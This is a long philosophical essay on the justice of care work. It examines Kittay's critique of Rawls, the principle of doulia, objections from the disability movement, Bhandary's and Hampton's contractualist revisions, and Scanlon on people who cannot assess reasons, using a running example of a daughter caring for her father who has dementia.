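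In a passage quoted in the University of Waterloo's *Kittay's critique of Rawls*, Rawls explains that he is putting aside people with disabilities so grave that they could never be normal contributing members of society. He thought it obvious that everyone has duties towards them, but premature to ask whether his theory could be extended to such cases. Kittay objects that care is too large a part of any society's work to leave until its basic institutions are in place. By then, their designers will have built them around workers who have nobody to look after.

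Kittay's criticism begins with the people who choose Rawls's principles. Rawls made them heads of households who care about the next generation, and assumed that everyone is vulnerable to attack. Kittay replies that dependants are far more vulnerable than other people, and that carers have to protect someone else as well as themselves. She objects that choosers behind the veil of ignorance may consider that they might be dependants or carers, but the procedure doesn't require them to. Patheos' *For Mother's Day* (2013), an essay defending Rawls, answers that the choosers know the general facts of human life and so could hardly overlook dependence.

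Kittay then considers two readings of the assumption that citizens cooperate fully over a complete life. If it means that they can contribute at every moment, it is true of nobody. It could also mean that they contribute over their lives as a whole, with periods of dependence, which is true of most people, including Luis, who has a working life behind him. But this reading leaves out Sesha and does not address who cares for people while they are dependent. On a narrow view of contribution, Ana would even seem to have stopped cooperating during the years she spends with Luis.

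Rawls also calls citizens free because they are "self-originating sources of valid claims". Their claims on institutions carry weight in their own right and do not derive from duties they owe to others. Kittay doubts that this describes carers. If Ana asks the council for a hoist to lift Luis out of bed, the claim begins with his need, and she makes it because she is responsible for him. In later work Rawls allowed for claims based on duties that people affirm as their own, which probably covers most carers, including reluctant ones. So this objection seems weaker than the others, but a theory that assigns each citizen one person's claims may still fail to account for Ana making claims for both herself and Luis.

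Rawls's most fundamental omission of care is in his account of the "moral powers" that make people free and equal citizens. He lists a sense of justice and the capacity to form one's own idea of a good life. Kittay adds the capacity to care. She argues that this capacity is just as characteristically human, because almost all human cultures look after people who are old, ill or disabled, a practice with no convenient biological explanation. She also refuses to treat the capacity merely as a means of raising people who can reason.

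This matters because Rawls derives what a just society must distribute from what people with the two moral powers need. His list of "primary goods" contains liberties and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect, but not care. Kittay would add care, so that people would be entitled to expect it if they became dependent, support if they had to care for someone else, and somebody to take over the care of their dependants if they could not go on. Ana might have a fair income and still worry about who would look after Luis if she broke her leg.

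Rawls did come to accept that raising children is socially necessary work. As the University of Waterloo notes, he mentioned with some sympathy a proposal that the law should entitle a wife who does this work to an equal share of her husband's income. This would help many mothers but not Ana, because her dependant is her father and the person with the salary is her brother.

Scanlon makes none of these assumptions about citizens, and his requirement that agreement be unforced rules out Marco's kind of bargaining. Kittay's criticisms of Rawls therefore do not refute Scanlon, though they show that he needs to explain how comparing generic reasons would give full weight to secondary dependency.

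### Some mother's child, and the principle of doulia

Kittay's account of equality starts from the saying that everyone is "some mother's child", which is true of a person only because somebody else, not necessarily a biological parent, did the mothering. Philosophers usually base equality on something each individual possesses, such as reason. Hamrouni (2015), in *La dépendance, les services publics, le care et le discours familialiste*, explains that Kittay replaces this "individual-based" equality with "connection-based" equality, in which people have claims as members of relationships and not only as separate citizens.

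The saying applies to carers as much as to dependants. If Luis deserves care because he is some mother's child, Ana deserves it for the same reason. Kittay observes that people who have worked hard for someone else may use these words to remind others, or themselves, that they need care too. Because carers also deserve care, she denies that care ethics requires self-sacrifice. Ana might have to put off her own needs, but nobody may ask her to give them up.

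One objection is that some mothers abandon their children. Kittay answers that anyone who survived infancy must have received care from somebody. She also thinks an abandoned infant has full dignity if other people would have been willing to care for it. If nobody in the community would have been willing, she accepts that the infant does not yet have equal dignity. This is hard to accept, because an infant whom nobody wants seems to have as strong a claim to care as anyone could. The saying works better as an argument that carers matter as much as those they care for than as an explanation of why anyone matters.

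Kittay's principle of support for carers also requires a different idea of reciprocity. In an ordinary exchange, each person returns what the other gave. Luis cannot do this, so on that model Ana would be owed nothing for her work. Kittay takes her alternative from the doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. She calls it "doulia", the principle that wider society owes support to those who care for dependants.

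Doulia rests on what Kittay calls nested dependencies. Luis relies on Ana, Ana relies on the people who support her, and they rely on others. The people who help Ana need not have received anything from her. Reiheld quotes Kittay's informal version, "what goes around comes around", and adds an argument about fairness. Families bear most of the burden of looking after dependants, but the whole society benefits, so people and firms that do nothing to support carers are free riders.

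To account for dependence, Kittay adds a third principle of justice to Rawls's two, which protect equal liberties and limit social and economic inequalities. Under her principle, people would receive care according to their need and give it according to their capacity, and social institutions would support carers so that resources and opportunities remained open to them. Rawls already requires inequalities to benefit the worst off, but Nussbaum points out that he identifies the worst off by income and wealth alone. Sesha's family is financially comfortable, so neither she nor a parent who looked after her full-time would count as worst off.

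Kittay has widened her view of who is owed doulia since 1999. The second edition of *Love's Labor* gives more attention to women who leave their own families to look after children in richer countries. A government could support its own citizens generously by recruiting such women cheaply, and the women's own children would suffer for it. Kittay now thinks that a principle that applies only within a country's borders cannot be right.

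### Family leave and welfare

In *Taking Dependency Seriously* (1995), Kittay applied these ideas to the American Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993. The Act entitles many employees to twelve weeks of leave a year to look after a new baby or a seriously ill child, spouse or parent. The leave is unpaid, small employers are exempt, and the list of relatives is short. Ana could have taken it and kept her job for those twelve weeks, but she would have needed somebody else's money to live on, and Luis's dementia will last for years. A man could not take the leave to care for a dying friend who has no family. The Act gives some carers the time they need but does not reduce their secondary dependency.

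Doulia would require longer, paid leave for a wider range of relationships. American law has not moved steadily in that direction. Barzilay (2013), in *Back to the Future*, notes that the Supreme Court weakened the Family and Medical Leave Act in *Coleman v. Court of Appeals of Maryland*, even as interest in strengthening it was growing in Congress.

Kittay's other main example is welfare. Until 1996 a programme called Aid to Families with Dependent Children paid cash to poor families, many of them headed by single mothers. Its replacement put much more pressure on recipients to take jobs. Reiheld reports Kittay's view that politicians on both the right and the left assumed that people become full citizens only by earning a wage. On the principle of doulia, a mother raising small children alone is already doing socially necessary work, so society owes her the payment.

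Kittay would restore and expand the programme. She would also pay people who care for dependent relatives at home, without a means test. Some of this money would go to carers with rich husbands. This is less wasteful than it looks, because a husband's money is not his wife's, and the theory of cooperative conflicts implies that an income of her own would strengthen her position even if the household did not need it.

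Nussbaum observes that all these measures are familiar liberal policies, and that even payment for carers has a liberal rationale, since it treats them as active workers. She therefore thinks Kittay exaggerates how far political theory has to change. Nussbaum seems right about the policies, and this favours reading Kittay as wanting to supplement Rawls.

Kittay has become less sure that the state should be the main source of support. She told Careful Thinking that she once regarded it as the "ultimate form of doulia", but now worries about the power this would give it. She is more interested than before in communities whose members care for one another, although she says disabled people who do this often still need someone without disabilities to help.

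### The disability movement's objection

Many disabled people dislike being called dependent, and the word does carry contempt. Kittay recalls in *Dependency* that when Mitt Romney, the 2012 presidential candidate, described 47 per cent of Americans as dependent, the public took it as an insult and his campaign suffered.

The disability movement objects to more than the word. The British sociologist Michael Oliver argued that economic, political and social forces, rather than physical limitations, create disabled people's dependence. The writer Nancy Mairs, who uses a wheelchair, gives an example in a passage Kittay quotes. She probably could not get up the steps to a friend's front door, through the bathroom doorway or onto the toilet. If she has to ask someone to lift her, she argues, the builder of the house is as much to blame as her multiple sclerosis.

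Judy Heumann, a founder of the Independent Living Movement, redefined independence as making one's own decisions, whoever does the physical work. On this view, a woman who cannot lift a spoon is independent if she decides what to eat and when, and her assistant resembles a prosthesis. Campaigners feared that care would take such decisions away. Kittay quotes a British council of disabled people's organisations, which complained that "looking after" people had turned many of them into passive recipients of professional help, and had done more for the careers of service providers than for them. Kittay accepts that carers can dominate. A farmer who grows our food has no say over when we go to bed, but a care worker may control the most intimate details of someone's day.

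Kittay's main reply is that independence of this kind depends on somebody else's work. Even if independence is a state of mind, other people still have to do the washing, dressing and toileting, and she asks what independence they have while they serve as instruments of another person's will. When we praise independence and look down on dependence, we stop noticing their work, and so create "one oppression in the effort to alleviate another". She adds that an ideal based on choice leaves out people with serious cognitive impairments. She also thinks it significant that the Americans with Disabilities Act (1990) promotes independence partly to save the billions of dollars that dependence costs.

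This reply is stronger against governments that want cheap independence than against Heumann. A disabled person can decide when to get up without exploiting the person who helps. An assistant with decent pay, regular hours and the right to refuse abuse can carry out somebody else's decisions much as a secretary does. Kittay prefers relationships with affection, and she is surely right about Sesha. But an adult who needs help in the shower may prefer a polite professional to someone whose feelings she has to consider.

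Kittay partly guards against domination by holding that help counts as care only if it suits the person and the person can take it up. This sets a good standard for carers, but it does little for the resident of a bad nursing home, because denying that his treatment is care does not make him any freer. Kittay herself says the tension between demanding support and preventing domination by those who give it is still something to puzzle through.

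How much independence matters also varies between dependants. Nussbaum contrasts Sesha with her own nephew Arthur, who has Asperger's and Tourette's syndromes. She hopes he will one day hold a job, vote and live alone. For him, she argues, being some mother's child is not enough, and a just society would also help him become his own person. Oliver's argument fits Mairs closely and Arthur in part. It fits Luis much less well, since no ramp or change of attitude would let him live alone, though better services could let him make more of his own decisions.

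### Whether supporting carers makes women equal

Hamrouni thinks Kittay gives one of the strongest arguments for including disabled people and their carers in the social contract. Under some rival theories of equality, Luis would get help but Ana would not. The philosopher Eric Rakowski, for example, holds that people who choose unpaid or badly paid activities should expect to live more modestly, so Ana would have to accept her poverty as a consequence of her altruism. Kittay treats carer and dependant as a unit, so she can explain why justice for one requires support for the other.

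Hamrouni doubts, however, that this model would make women equal to men. Kittay wants to pay for the work of care, whoever does it, and she wants men to do more of it. But when a couple has to decide who will stay at home with a sick parent, the household usually loses less income if the woman stops working, because the man usually earns more. A carer's allowance makes that choice easier still. Hamrouni borrows the philosopher Marilyn Frye's image of a cage, in which no single bar looks able to hold anyone. The allowance forces nobody to stay at home, but combined with unequal pay and unequal expectations it can become another bar. It also cannot restore the friendships and the part in public life that a woman loses when she spends her days at home and in the hospital.

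Some old figures from Sweden, which Nussbaum takes from the legal scholar Joan Williams, support this worry. Generous public policies evidently do not persuade men to use them. In 1986, when Sweden had such policies, women took 52 days of leave for every day that men took, and 43 per cent of working women had part-time jobs.

Hamrouni also accuses Kittay of romanticising the family. Kittay writes that for the most vulnerable people, relatives are often the last protection against an uncaring society. Hamrouni replies that relatives also neglect and abuse disabled women and frail old people, and that treating a family as one loving unit makes such harm harder to see. She adds that governments have used similar praise of home care to justify closing public institutions to save money, which sent the work back to women just as many were taking paid jobs outside the home.

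Hamrouni considers having the state reserve part of any care leave for men and even oblige them to take it, as some scholars have proposed for new fathers. She prefers to move much more care into public institutions, provided they are small and humane and do not run on standardised routines.

Neither remedy conflicts with doulia. A good day centre for Luis would support Ana at least as well as a monthly payment, and would let her go back to work. Hamrouni's criticism is more damaging to Kittay's view of who should do the caring. As Hamrouni reads her, the duty falls on whoever already loves the dependant. Marco could then shrink his share by caring less about his father, and daughters raised to be attentive would go on doing most of the work. Kittay's third principle, that people should give care according to their capacity, would make it harder for Marco to avoid his share.

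## How contractualists answer, and why they think carers need the contract test

If the duty to care falls on whoever already loves the dependant, Marco can escape it by loving Luis less, and Ana bears more of it because she loves him more. Defenders of contract theories think their approach can expose arrangements like this. Some argue that most of the care ethicists' objections apply to Gauthier or Rawls but not to Scanlon. Others accept much of the case against Rawls and rewrite his theory to include care. The American philosopher Jean Hampton went further. She thought that love makes people easy to exploit, so carers need a contract test more than most people do.

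### Which theories the objections hit

In *From Contracts to Capabilities and Back Again*, Fitzpatrick (2008) defends an approach like Scanlon's. Kittay's influence on social policy prompted the article, but most of it responds to Nussbaum, who shares many of Kittay's criticisms of Rawls. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum proposes that a just society should secure certain capabilities for everyone, such as being able to stay healthy, play and form attachments. She objects that contract theorists treat people as bargainers who cooperate for their own gain. She thinks people would never cooperate without already having some sympathy for each other.

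Fitzpatrick replies that Scanlon's parties are not bargainers, because their wish to justify themselves to one another puts them in a moral relation before any question of advantage arises. Scanlon also does not use the "original position", Rawls's imagined situation in which self-interested parties choose principles behind the veil of ignorance.

Contractarians remain a fair target. Since they require each party to gain from cooperating, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they have no direct reason to include Luis, who has nothing left to offer. Five common objections to contract theories apply to the three branches very unevenly:

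| Objection | Gauthier | Rawls | Scanlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties are self-interested | Applies | Applies in part: the choosers seek their own advantage, but the veil makes them consider every position | Does not apply: the parties want to justify themselves to others |
| Morality is a deal for mutual advantage | Applies | Applies in part: the terms must be fair, but they hold among people who can cooperate | Does not apply |
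| The parties have roughly equal power | Applies: people with little to offer or threaten get poor terms or none | Applies in part: the veil removes bargaining power, but Rawls assumes abilities in the normal range | Does not apply to power, though some people cannot give or weigh reasons |
| People choose their obligations | Applies in part: morality binds those who gain by it | Applies in part: nobody chooses the society they are born into, but Rawls says little about unchosen duties of care | Does not apply, though the origin of these duties needs explaining |
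| The theory ignores particular relationships | Applies | Applies in part: the choosers represent families but do not know whose | Applies in part: sons and daughters can have generic reasons, which may still miss what one father needs |

Scanlon's account of choice offers carers more than his critics tend to notice. He thinks that what matters is how good a person's options were. He therefore rejects what he calls the "Forfeiture View", on which people who could have chosen otherwise lose their right to complain about the result. On that view, Ana would have no complaint, because she could have kept her job. Fitzpatrick illustrates Scanlon's point with a bank teller who hands over the money at gunpoint. The teller could have refused, but nobody would condemn him.

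If Ana had kept working, she would have had to leave Luis alone all day or in whatever home would take him. She did choose, but her options were bad partly because Marco and the state offered so little. Scanlon can therefore reject Rakowski's conclusion that she must accept her poverty as a consequence of her altruism. Sample, in *Sexual Exploitation and the Social Contract*, similarly argues that contract theorists can and should criticise some sexual exchanges as exploitative even though both sides agreed to them.

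Fitzpatrick also gives a positive reason for keeping justification central. Nussbaum starts from benevolence and from ends that people already share, but these ends may be narrow or oppressive. Many families simply expect daughters to look after their fathers. This expectation may be unfair to a daughter even if everyone involved, including her, is benevolent. Contractualists can ask whether daughters have reason to reject it. This is a good argument against relying on benevolence alone, but it is weaker against Held, who also wants standards for judging existing practices of care.

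The reply that critics have chosen the wrong target shows only that Scanlon does not assume selfish or equally powerful people. A theory can avoid these assumptions and still deal badly with dependence. Fitzpatrick hopes that contractualists will treat unequal power as a reason for care and responsibility, but gives few details about what this would mean for someone in Ana's position.

Contractualists still face three objections. The first is about standing, because Luis can no longer offer or weigh reasons and contractualists have to explain how he counts in his own right. The second is about the source of duties, because it is not obvious why Marco owes Luis more than an equally rich stranger does. The third is about love, because someone who looks after her father on the grounds that nobody could reasonably reject a principle requiring it may seem to miss what matters most about him.

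### Building care into Rawls's theory

Rawls tried to bring family ties into his theory by making the choosers heads of families. According to Abbey, in *Feminist Interpretations of John Rawls*, the philosopher Jane English feared that this would make things worse. If the family is the basic unit, a chooser may weigh the benefits and burdens for the whole household and overlook how they are divided among its members. The head of Ana's family might think it well worth it for one daughter to give up her career so that everyone else can stop worrying.

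Asha Bhandary, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, has produced the most developed revision of Rawls on this point. In her article *Dependency in Justice* (2010), she accepts some of Kittay's changes in modified form. She rejects others, arguing that they are incompatible with Rawls and would still not make his theory include people who depend completely on others. Her book *Freedom to Care* (2020) turns these revisions into a theory she calls liberal dependency care.

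McKittrick-Sweitzer (2023), in *Introduction to Symposium on Asha Bhandary's Freedom to Care*, sets out how the theory works. Bhandary leaves the choosers self-interested but tells them that human beings can become extremely dependent. They therefore know that everyone needs care and wants to receive it, and that nobody wants caring for others to take over their life. Behind the veil, any of them might turn out to be Luis, Ana or Marco. Bhandary argues that they would choose four principles:

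- Everyone receives at least enough care to survive.
- Carers are not worse off because they are carers.
- Caring does not fall to social groups that are already disadvantaged.
- Caring does not fall to a small number of people, even if they have nothing else in common.

A monthly payment might satisfy the second principle for Ana, but it would not help satisfy the fourth if she still had to do all the work. The third would still not be satisfied in a society where most unpaid carers were poorer women.

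Bhandary also adds receiving care, but not giving it, to Rawls's list of primary goods. Kittay's proposed good covered both receiving care and being able to give it without undue sacrifice. Bhandary thinks this combines the interests of two people, which can conflict. Suppose Luis is calm only when Ana is at home, and Ana wants to go back to work. Kittay's principle of doulia requires support for both of them, but Bhandary objects that it gives too little guidance on whose needs should prevail. Treating Ana as someone with claims of her own at least makes the conflict visible.

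Surprisingly, Bhandary refuses to make the choosers in her theory caring. *The theory of liberal dependency care*, her reply to critics, explains that societies often secure care by treating some people as naturally caring. Her examples include the stereotype of the Black "mammy" in the United States and the Indian daughter-in-law who is expected to look after her husband's family. If the choosers were caring, they might accept the same demands, and nobody could then detect the exploitation from within the theory. Bhandary stresses that self-interest is a feature of the model and that she does not think real people are or ought to be selfish.

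To apply the principles, Bhandary proposes an "arrow of care map". Each arrow runs from a person who gives hands-on care to the person who receives it. An arrow's thickness shows how intense the care is, and its length shows how long the care lasts. A map of Ana's family would show one long, thick arrow from her to Luis, and none from Marco. A map of a whole society would show whether the people who give the most care belong to particular groups, and whether they get much care themselves. In one of Bhandary's examples, a Filipino man looks after an elderly white woman with Alzheimer's disease, and Bhandary asks whether his own mother's needs are going unmet.

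Bhandary also describes a game of "care chicken", in which everyone near a vulnerable person holds back to see who will give in first. Ana may simply have lost this game. To stop it, Bhandary would teach caring skills to people whom society has allowed to ignore others' needs, especially boys. People would then choose how much care to give. If too few volunteered, she would accept a form of conscription into a public care corps.

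The political theorist Daniel Engster, who defends a needs-based theory of care, finds this combination of free choice and conscription incongruous. Bhandary answers that without conscription, a society short of carers would fall back on social pressure, usually on women and people of colour. This seems a fair answer, because Ana's relatives have in effect conscripted her already. But a conscript may wash and feed Luis without noticing that he is frightened, so the policy could share care work more fairly while making the care worse.

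Engster's more serious objection, as Bhandary reports it, is that the theory "fails to support decent care for all". It guarantees the care people need to survive, and Bhandary says that how much more they receive will depend on the system they live in. Luis could survive for years in a clean room where nobody talked to him. Bhandary agrees that a just society would meet everyone's legitimate needs, but she wants a theory that can also deal with scarcity and keep track of who does the work. Engster seems right that a rule protecting Ana does not ensure that Luis has a life worth living, but Bhandary also seems right that promising Luis decent care does not protect Ana.

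People with severe cognitive disabilities present a further problem. The philosopher Clark Wolf argues that Bhandary relies too much on Hume's idea that justice holds between people who can benefit each other, which would give lower priority to the claims of people who cannot cooperate. He thinks the original position should represent everyone to whom justice is owed. Bhandary replies that the choosers are not the only people who count. She treats their rationality as a device for finding fair terms, and takes it as a considered judgement that justice is owed to people with all kinds of disabilities. This avoids the exclusion, but it bases their claim to justice on that judgement, when a contract theorist might have hoped to derive it from the contract.

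Bhandary adopts a solution from Cynthia Stark and Samuel Freeman. Rawls's theory has several stages. The parties first choose principles of justice, and delegates then write a constitution with more information. Stark keeps Rawls's assumption that everyone can cooperate for the first stage but drops it for the second, when the delegates set a minimum level of support. The delegates know that some citizens will never be able to work, so they have to make the minimum cover those citizens too. The change relies on a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* also draws, between being able to choose principles and being subject to them. The solution's weakness is that it includes people like Sesha only as recipients of a minimum, after others have settled how to divide everything else.

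Christie Hartley, another philosopher in the contract tradition, changes what counts as cooperation. On her view, people contribute to a society by taking part in relationships, and not only by producing goods. Sesha, who enjoys company and responds to the people around her, would then be a contributor. Hartley's proposal fits care ethics better than Stark's because it treats relationships as part of what a society is for. But it still makes standing depend on contribution, and it leaves in doubt the standing of people who can hardly respond at all.

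Amy Baehr, a feminist liberal, has worked on how such theories should be justified. In a classification that McKittrick-Sweitzer describes, a "shallow" liberalism relies on values that citizens with different outlooks share, without claiming to know the ultimate truth about morality. A "wide" liberalism applies to private life as well as politics. Bhandary classifies her own theory as both. This combination is useful to liberals because it would let them criticise how a family divides its work without requiring the family to accept a complete moral philosophy.

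Elizabeth Edenberg doubts that Bhandary's theory is this shallow. The theory requires schools to teach skills for questioning one's circumstances, which some religious parents would reject because they believe in fixed roles for men and women. Edenberg thinks a justification addressed to such parents is possible but missing. Bhandary replies that openly stating her values shows people more respect than relying only on supposedly shared ones. That may be true, but her theory then offers less justification to a family that sincerely believes caring for Luis is his daughter's job.

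### Hampton's test for relationships

These revisions protect carers through the rules of a whole society. Hampton wanted a test that people could apply to their own relationships, and she proposed one in "Feminist Contractarianism", an essay from the early 1990s later reprinted in her collection *The Intrinsic Worth of Persons*.

She started from a worry about care ethics that many feminists shared. Superson (2024), in *Feminist Ethics*, reviews several versions of it. Sarah Hoagland objected to modelling morality on a mother whose care the child never returns. Other critics feared that women who judge their success by how well their children do will lose touch with their own needs. Claudia Card suggested that some of women's caring is misplaced gratitude towards men who have the power to abuse or protect them. Superson thinks these criticisms nearly stopped the development of care ethics.

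Hampton found the same danger in Gilligan's interviews with Jake and Amy. Gilligan had defended Amy's way of reasoning, but Hampton thought Amy was so ready to serve others that she was almost servile, and that Jake gave too little weight to anyone but himself. As adults, people like Jake could benefit greatly from people like Amy. Hampton took the idea from Hobbes that morality should not require anyone to become prey for others.

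In her test, two people who are already in a relationship ask whether both could reasonably accept the way it shares out costs and benefits if they had to settle this in an "informed, unforced agreement", each thinking only of their own interests. They leave out any costs and benefits that are themselves side effects of the affection or duty between them.

The contract test therefore excludes affection and duty in two ways. They do not count as motives, because people who love someone will accept terms that nobody should offer them. They also do not count as burdens or benefits, partly because nobody can share them out. In Hampton's example of a teenager in trouble, which McKittrick-Sweitzer quotes, the parents can divide the work of running the household but not the pain that one of them feels. Another good reason is that if Ana's love for Luis counted as a benefit to her, Marco would owe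 her less help the more she loved Luis.

Suppose Ana and her brother Marco apply the test to the care of their father, Luis, who needs someone with him day and night. They count the burdens they can divide, including broken sleep, lifting and washing, lost wages and a smaller pension. They leave out Ana's grief, her pleasure when Luis remembers her name, and Marco's guilt. They then imagine that each of them is well informed, free to refuse and concerned only with their own interests. Marco could easily accept the present arrangement, under which he contributes nothing, but it fails the test because Ana, who bears every burden, could not accept it.

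Both of them might accept a different division, in which Marco pays for a carer three days a week and looks after Luis himself for a month each summer. The test rules out their current division without picking out a single correct one. It also explains why the current division has lasted. Apart from her love and sense of duty, Ana has no reason to accept it, so Marco has been relying on them to get out of his share. Relatives who say that Ana "wouldn't have it any other way" may be right about her feelings, and that is why the unfairness is hard to see.

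The result depends on assuming that someone must look after Luis and that Ana and Marco share the responsibility. If they were concerned only with themselves, they might agree to leave him without care. Hampton's test can therefore help people divide duties of care, but it cannot show where these duties come from.

Hampton's test does not imply that Luis is cheating Ana, even though he receives a great deal and gives little back, so that a self-interested Ana would refuse the arrangement. Hampton was concerned with relationships that can benefit both people, and with whether one of them uses the other's love or duty to take more than a fair share. Luis is not doing this, because he needs what he takes and cannot return it, whereas Marco could help and does not.

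Hampton called her view contractarian, but it differs from Gauthier's. Hobbes thought that a person's value was the price others would pay for the use of their power. Superson explains that Hampton replaced this with Kant's idea that everyone has intrinsic worth, so that nobody's interests count for less because they have little to bargain with. The word "reasonably" in her test means that each party may insist only on legitimate interests. Hampton left it to other philosophers to develop a theory of what these are, and warned that without one people would fall back on vague intuitions. For example, if Marco claims that his career abroad is a legitimate interest, the test gives Ana no way to show him how much it should weigh.

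Scanlon can offer much of the same protection without asking anyone to imagine being selfish. Ana may be so devoted to Luis that she sees nothing to complain about, but anyone in her position would have generic reasons to object to a principle that left all the work to one child. Her attachment can also give her good reason to reject a principle that would free her from caring by sending Luis somewhere she could rarely visit. Hampton's exercise may still be easier to use at home, where someone like Ana needs help noticing that she has a complaint.

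Both tests can miss unfairness that comes from outside the family. As Hamrouni noted, unequal pay can make it cheapest for the woman in a couple to stop work. Even a self-interested Ana might accept this if Marco sent her money. Superson describes how such decisions, each sensible on its own, together lead employers to see women as unreliable workers and pay them even less. Bhandary's map could reveal this pattern, which two people comparing their own burdens and benefits are unlikely to notice.

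### How care ethicists can respond

One response is that care already includes care for oneself. Kittay and Held both deny that good care requires self-sacrifice, which answers the charge that they tell women to be servile. But this does much less to protect carers. Ana learns that she ought to rest, but not how much of Luis's care she may refuse to do so, and Marco learns nothing from it. In practice, Ana may just have to look after herself on top of her existing care work. Bhandary points out that a person can have excellent caring skills and still put others' needs so far ahead of her own that her health suffers.

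A better response is that exploitation is itself a failure of care. If Marco paid attention to his sister, he would see that she is exhausted. This response rightly places the fault with him. It also covers a failure that Hampton's test leaves out, because a brother who pays exactly half the bills but never asks how Ana is has still failed her.

But Marco may care quite a lot. He may ring every Sunday, worry about Ana all week and sincerely believe that she is managing. To show him that this is not enough, a care ethicist needs a view about how much of the work is his. *Love, Fairness, and Sharing a Life* (Sicilia 2026) quotes Held's presumption that mothers and fathers should divide each of the tasks of supporting and bringing up children equally. A care ethicist could extend this to brothers and sisters. The response would then succeed, but only because it brings in a standard of fairness.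 Hampton is right that care needs such a standard, but this does not show that the standard has to come from a contract.

Care ethicists can also object that the test misdescribes what Ana values. She does not see the hours with her father as a burden to trade against wages, and asking her to pretend that she does may seem insulting. The objection has a long history outside care ethics. Sicilia cites philosophers who thought that affection makes justice irrelevant within families, and a husband in one study who benefited from a similar view. He resisted doing more housework because fairness seemed to him an impersonal idea "rudely imposed on love".

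Sicilia argues that fairness can be part of what makes an act loving. People who share a life express their love partly by sharing its work and rewards, and a division that ignores fairness does not count as sharing, just as someone who promises to share a snack and secretly keeps most of it has not shared it. Partners don't have to track their shares all day, because fair habits soon become automatic. People who care about fairness often speak up for the other person, as Marco would if he insisted that Ana take a holiday while he looked after Luis.

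The argument is about romantic partners, and it fits Ana and Marco less well because they live in different countries and never set out to share a life. But they share a father, and if Marco says that he and Ana are looking after their father together, that is false unless Marco does some of the work.

Part of the objection still stands. Suppose Marco offers to pay for an excellent nursing home a hundred miles away. If Ana were concerned only with herself, she would accept at once and get her career back. In fact, the move would make her miserable, because she wants to be with her father while he still knows her. The arrangement would still pass Hampton's test, because the test sets aside the affection that causes her misery. The test is therefore a good way to find unfair burdens, but a poor guide to what Ana and Marco should do about them.

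Ana and Marco could use the contract test to settle what each of them owes and then depart from the result. Sicilia borrows the philosopher John Tomasi's point that people can generously waive a right only if they have it. Ana might tell Marco that half of the work is his, and that she will do some of his half because she wants the time with Luis. Marco would then know that she was giving him something.

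## People who cannot offer or weigh reasons

Ana and Marco can argue about who should look after their father, Luis, and each can reject unfair terms. Luis can no longer follow a sentence to its end, so he cannot ask whether a principle is fair to him. Contractualists think that we should treat people in ways we can justify to them, so they have to say whether Ana owes Luis himself a justification for how she treats him, or owes it only to other people. The same question arises for babies, and for people like Kittay's daughter Sesha, who has never been able to speak.

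Suppose a night carer ties Luis to his bed so that she can sleep, and nobody finds out. Everyone in this debate thinks she has done something bad, but they disagree about whether she has wronged Luis, as she would wrong a neighbour by locking him in his flat, or whether his distress is only a bad thing that people have reason to prevent.

### The argument for exclusion

The argument that contractualism leaves such people out is short:

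1. We can wrong a being only if we can owe it a justification.
2. We can owe a justification only to a being that can assess reasons.
3. Some human beings cannot assess reasons.
4. Therefore, we cannot wrong those human beings.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Contractualists can hardly give up the link between wronging people and owing them a justification, and their account of why people matter makes the second premise tempting too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they think the distinctive value of human life lies in the capacity to assess reasons, and that we respect this capacity by following principles that others could not reasonably reject. It is hard to see how we could respect this capacity in someone who lacks it.

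Scanlon nevertheless denies the second premise, because he thinks we can ask what someone would reject if they could understand the question. Kittay denies the first, since she thinks people matter because of their relationships. She also doubts that we can be sure of the third. The philosopher Jeff McMahan does not base morality on justification either, so he can reject the first premise. But he thinks human beings with very limited mental capacities have a lower moral status than other people, which many find just as hard to accept.

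The third premise covers people in different situations. A baby will normally learn to assess reasons, and Luis was able to assess them for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* sets dementia aside because it raises the separate question of whether someone who loses a capacity can keep the moral status that capacity gave them. The hardest case for contractualists is a person who has never been able to assess reasons and never will be.

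### Scanlon's answers

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon begins by limiting the scope of his theory. Benjamin Elmore explains in *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality* (2021) that Scanlon thinks an act can be open to serious moral objection without wronging anyone. Pain is bad whoever feels it, so someone who burns a cat for fun does wrong in this broad sense even if they owe the cat no justification.

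This would give Luis only limited protection. Scanlon says animals give us "impersonal" reasons, which cannot themselves be grounds for rejecting a principle. These reasons count only indirectly, for example when a principle would stop people from living in a way that respects an animal's value. Elmore complains that this puts animals in the same general category as the Grand Canyon. If Luis gave us only impersonal reasons, his terror at being tied down would count only through Ana's objection to having to ignore it, not as his own objection.

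Scanlon admits that this may not be enough even for animals, since torturing an animal can seem to be something we should feel guilty about towards the animal itself. Contractualists could allow for this by imagining a trustee who rejects principles on the animal's behalf. He leaves this option open but does not adopt it. On his view, the trustee would make little practical difference. It could object only to principles that cause pain, and causing pain needlessly is already wrong in the broad sense.

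Scanlon does use trustees for human beings. A baby is not a separate kind of creature from the adult it will normally become. As for people who will never be able to assess reasons, Scanlon says that the mere fact that a being is "of human born" gives us strong reason to give it the same status as other humans. He adds that we can wrong any being of a kind that is *normally* capable of judgment-sensitive attitudes, meaning attitudes for which it makes sense to ask someone's reasons, such as beliefs, intentions, hopes and fears. Most animals are neither born to humans nor members of such a kind, so Scanlon treats them differently from a disabled person with similar abilities.

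A trustee for a human being can object to more than pain. According to Scanlon, a severely disabled person has reason to want the same things as everyone else, as long as the person can benefit from them. Sesha's trustee could therefore reject a principle that let carers leave her all day without company or music, even if she was never in pain. But the trustee could not object that nobody had offered her a university place, because she could not benefit from one.

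If this works, Luis's inability to argue does not disadvantage him. We weigh his trustee's objection to Luis being tied down against the carer's objection to losing sleep, and the trustee's objection is clearly stronger.

### Who speaks for Luis, and by what standard

Silvers and Francis (2005) report in *Justice through Trust* that Nussbaum thinks contract theorists confuse who chooses the principles of justice with whom the principles are for. The principles then fail to protect people who cannot take part in choosing them. But people can need protections they could not have designed, such as a fire escape. A trustee keeps the two questions separate, because the trustee does the reasoning and Luis's interests still count.

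Nussbaum does not think trustees solve the problem. They would also be parties to the contract themselves, and she fears they would end up representing their own interests. Silvers and Francis agree that this is a fundamental worry. They add that we cannot tell whether this conflict of interest has distorted the result unless we have some independent way of knowing the dependant's interests.

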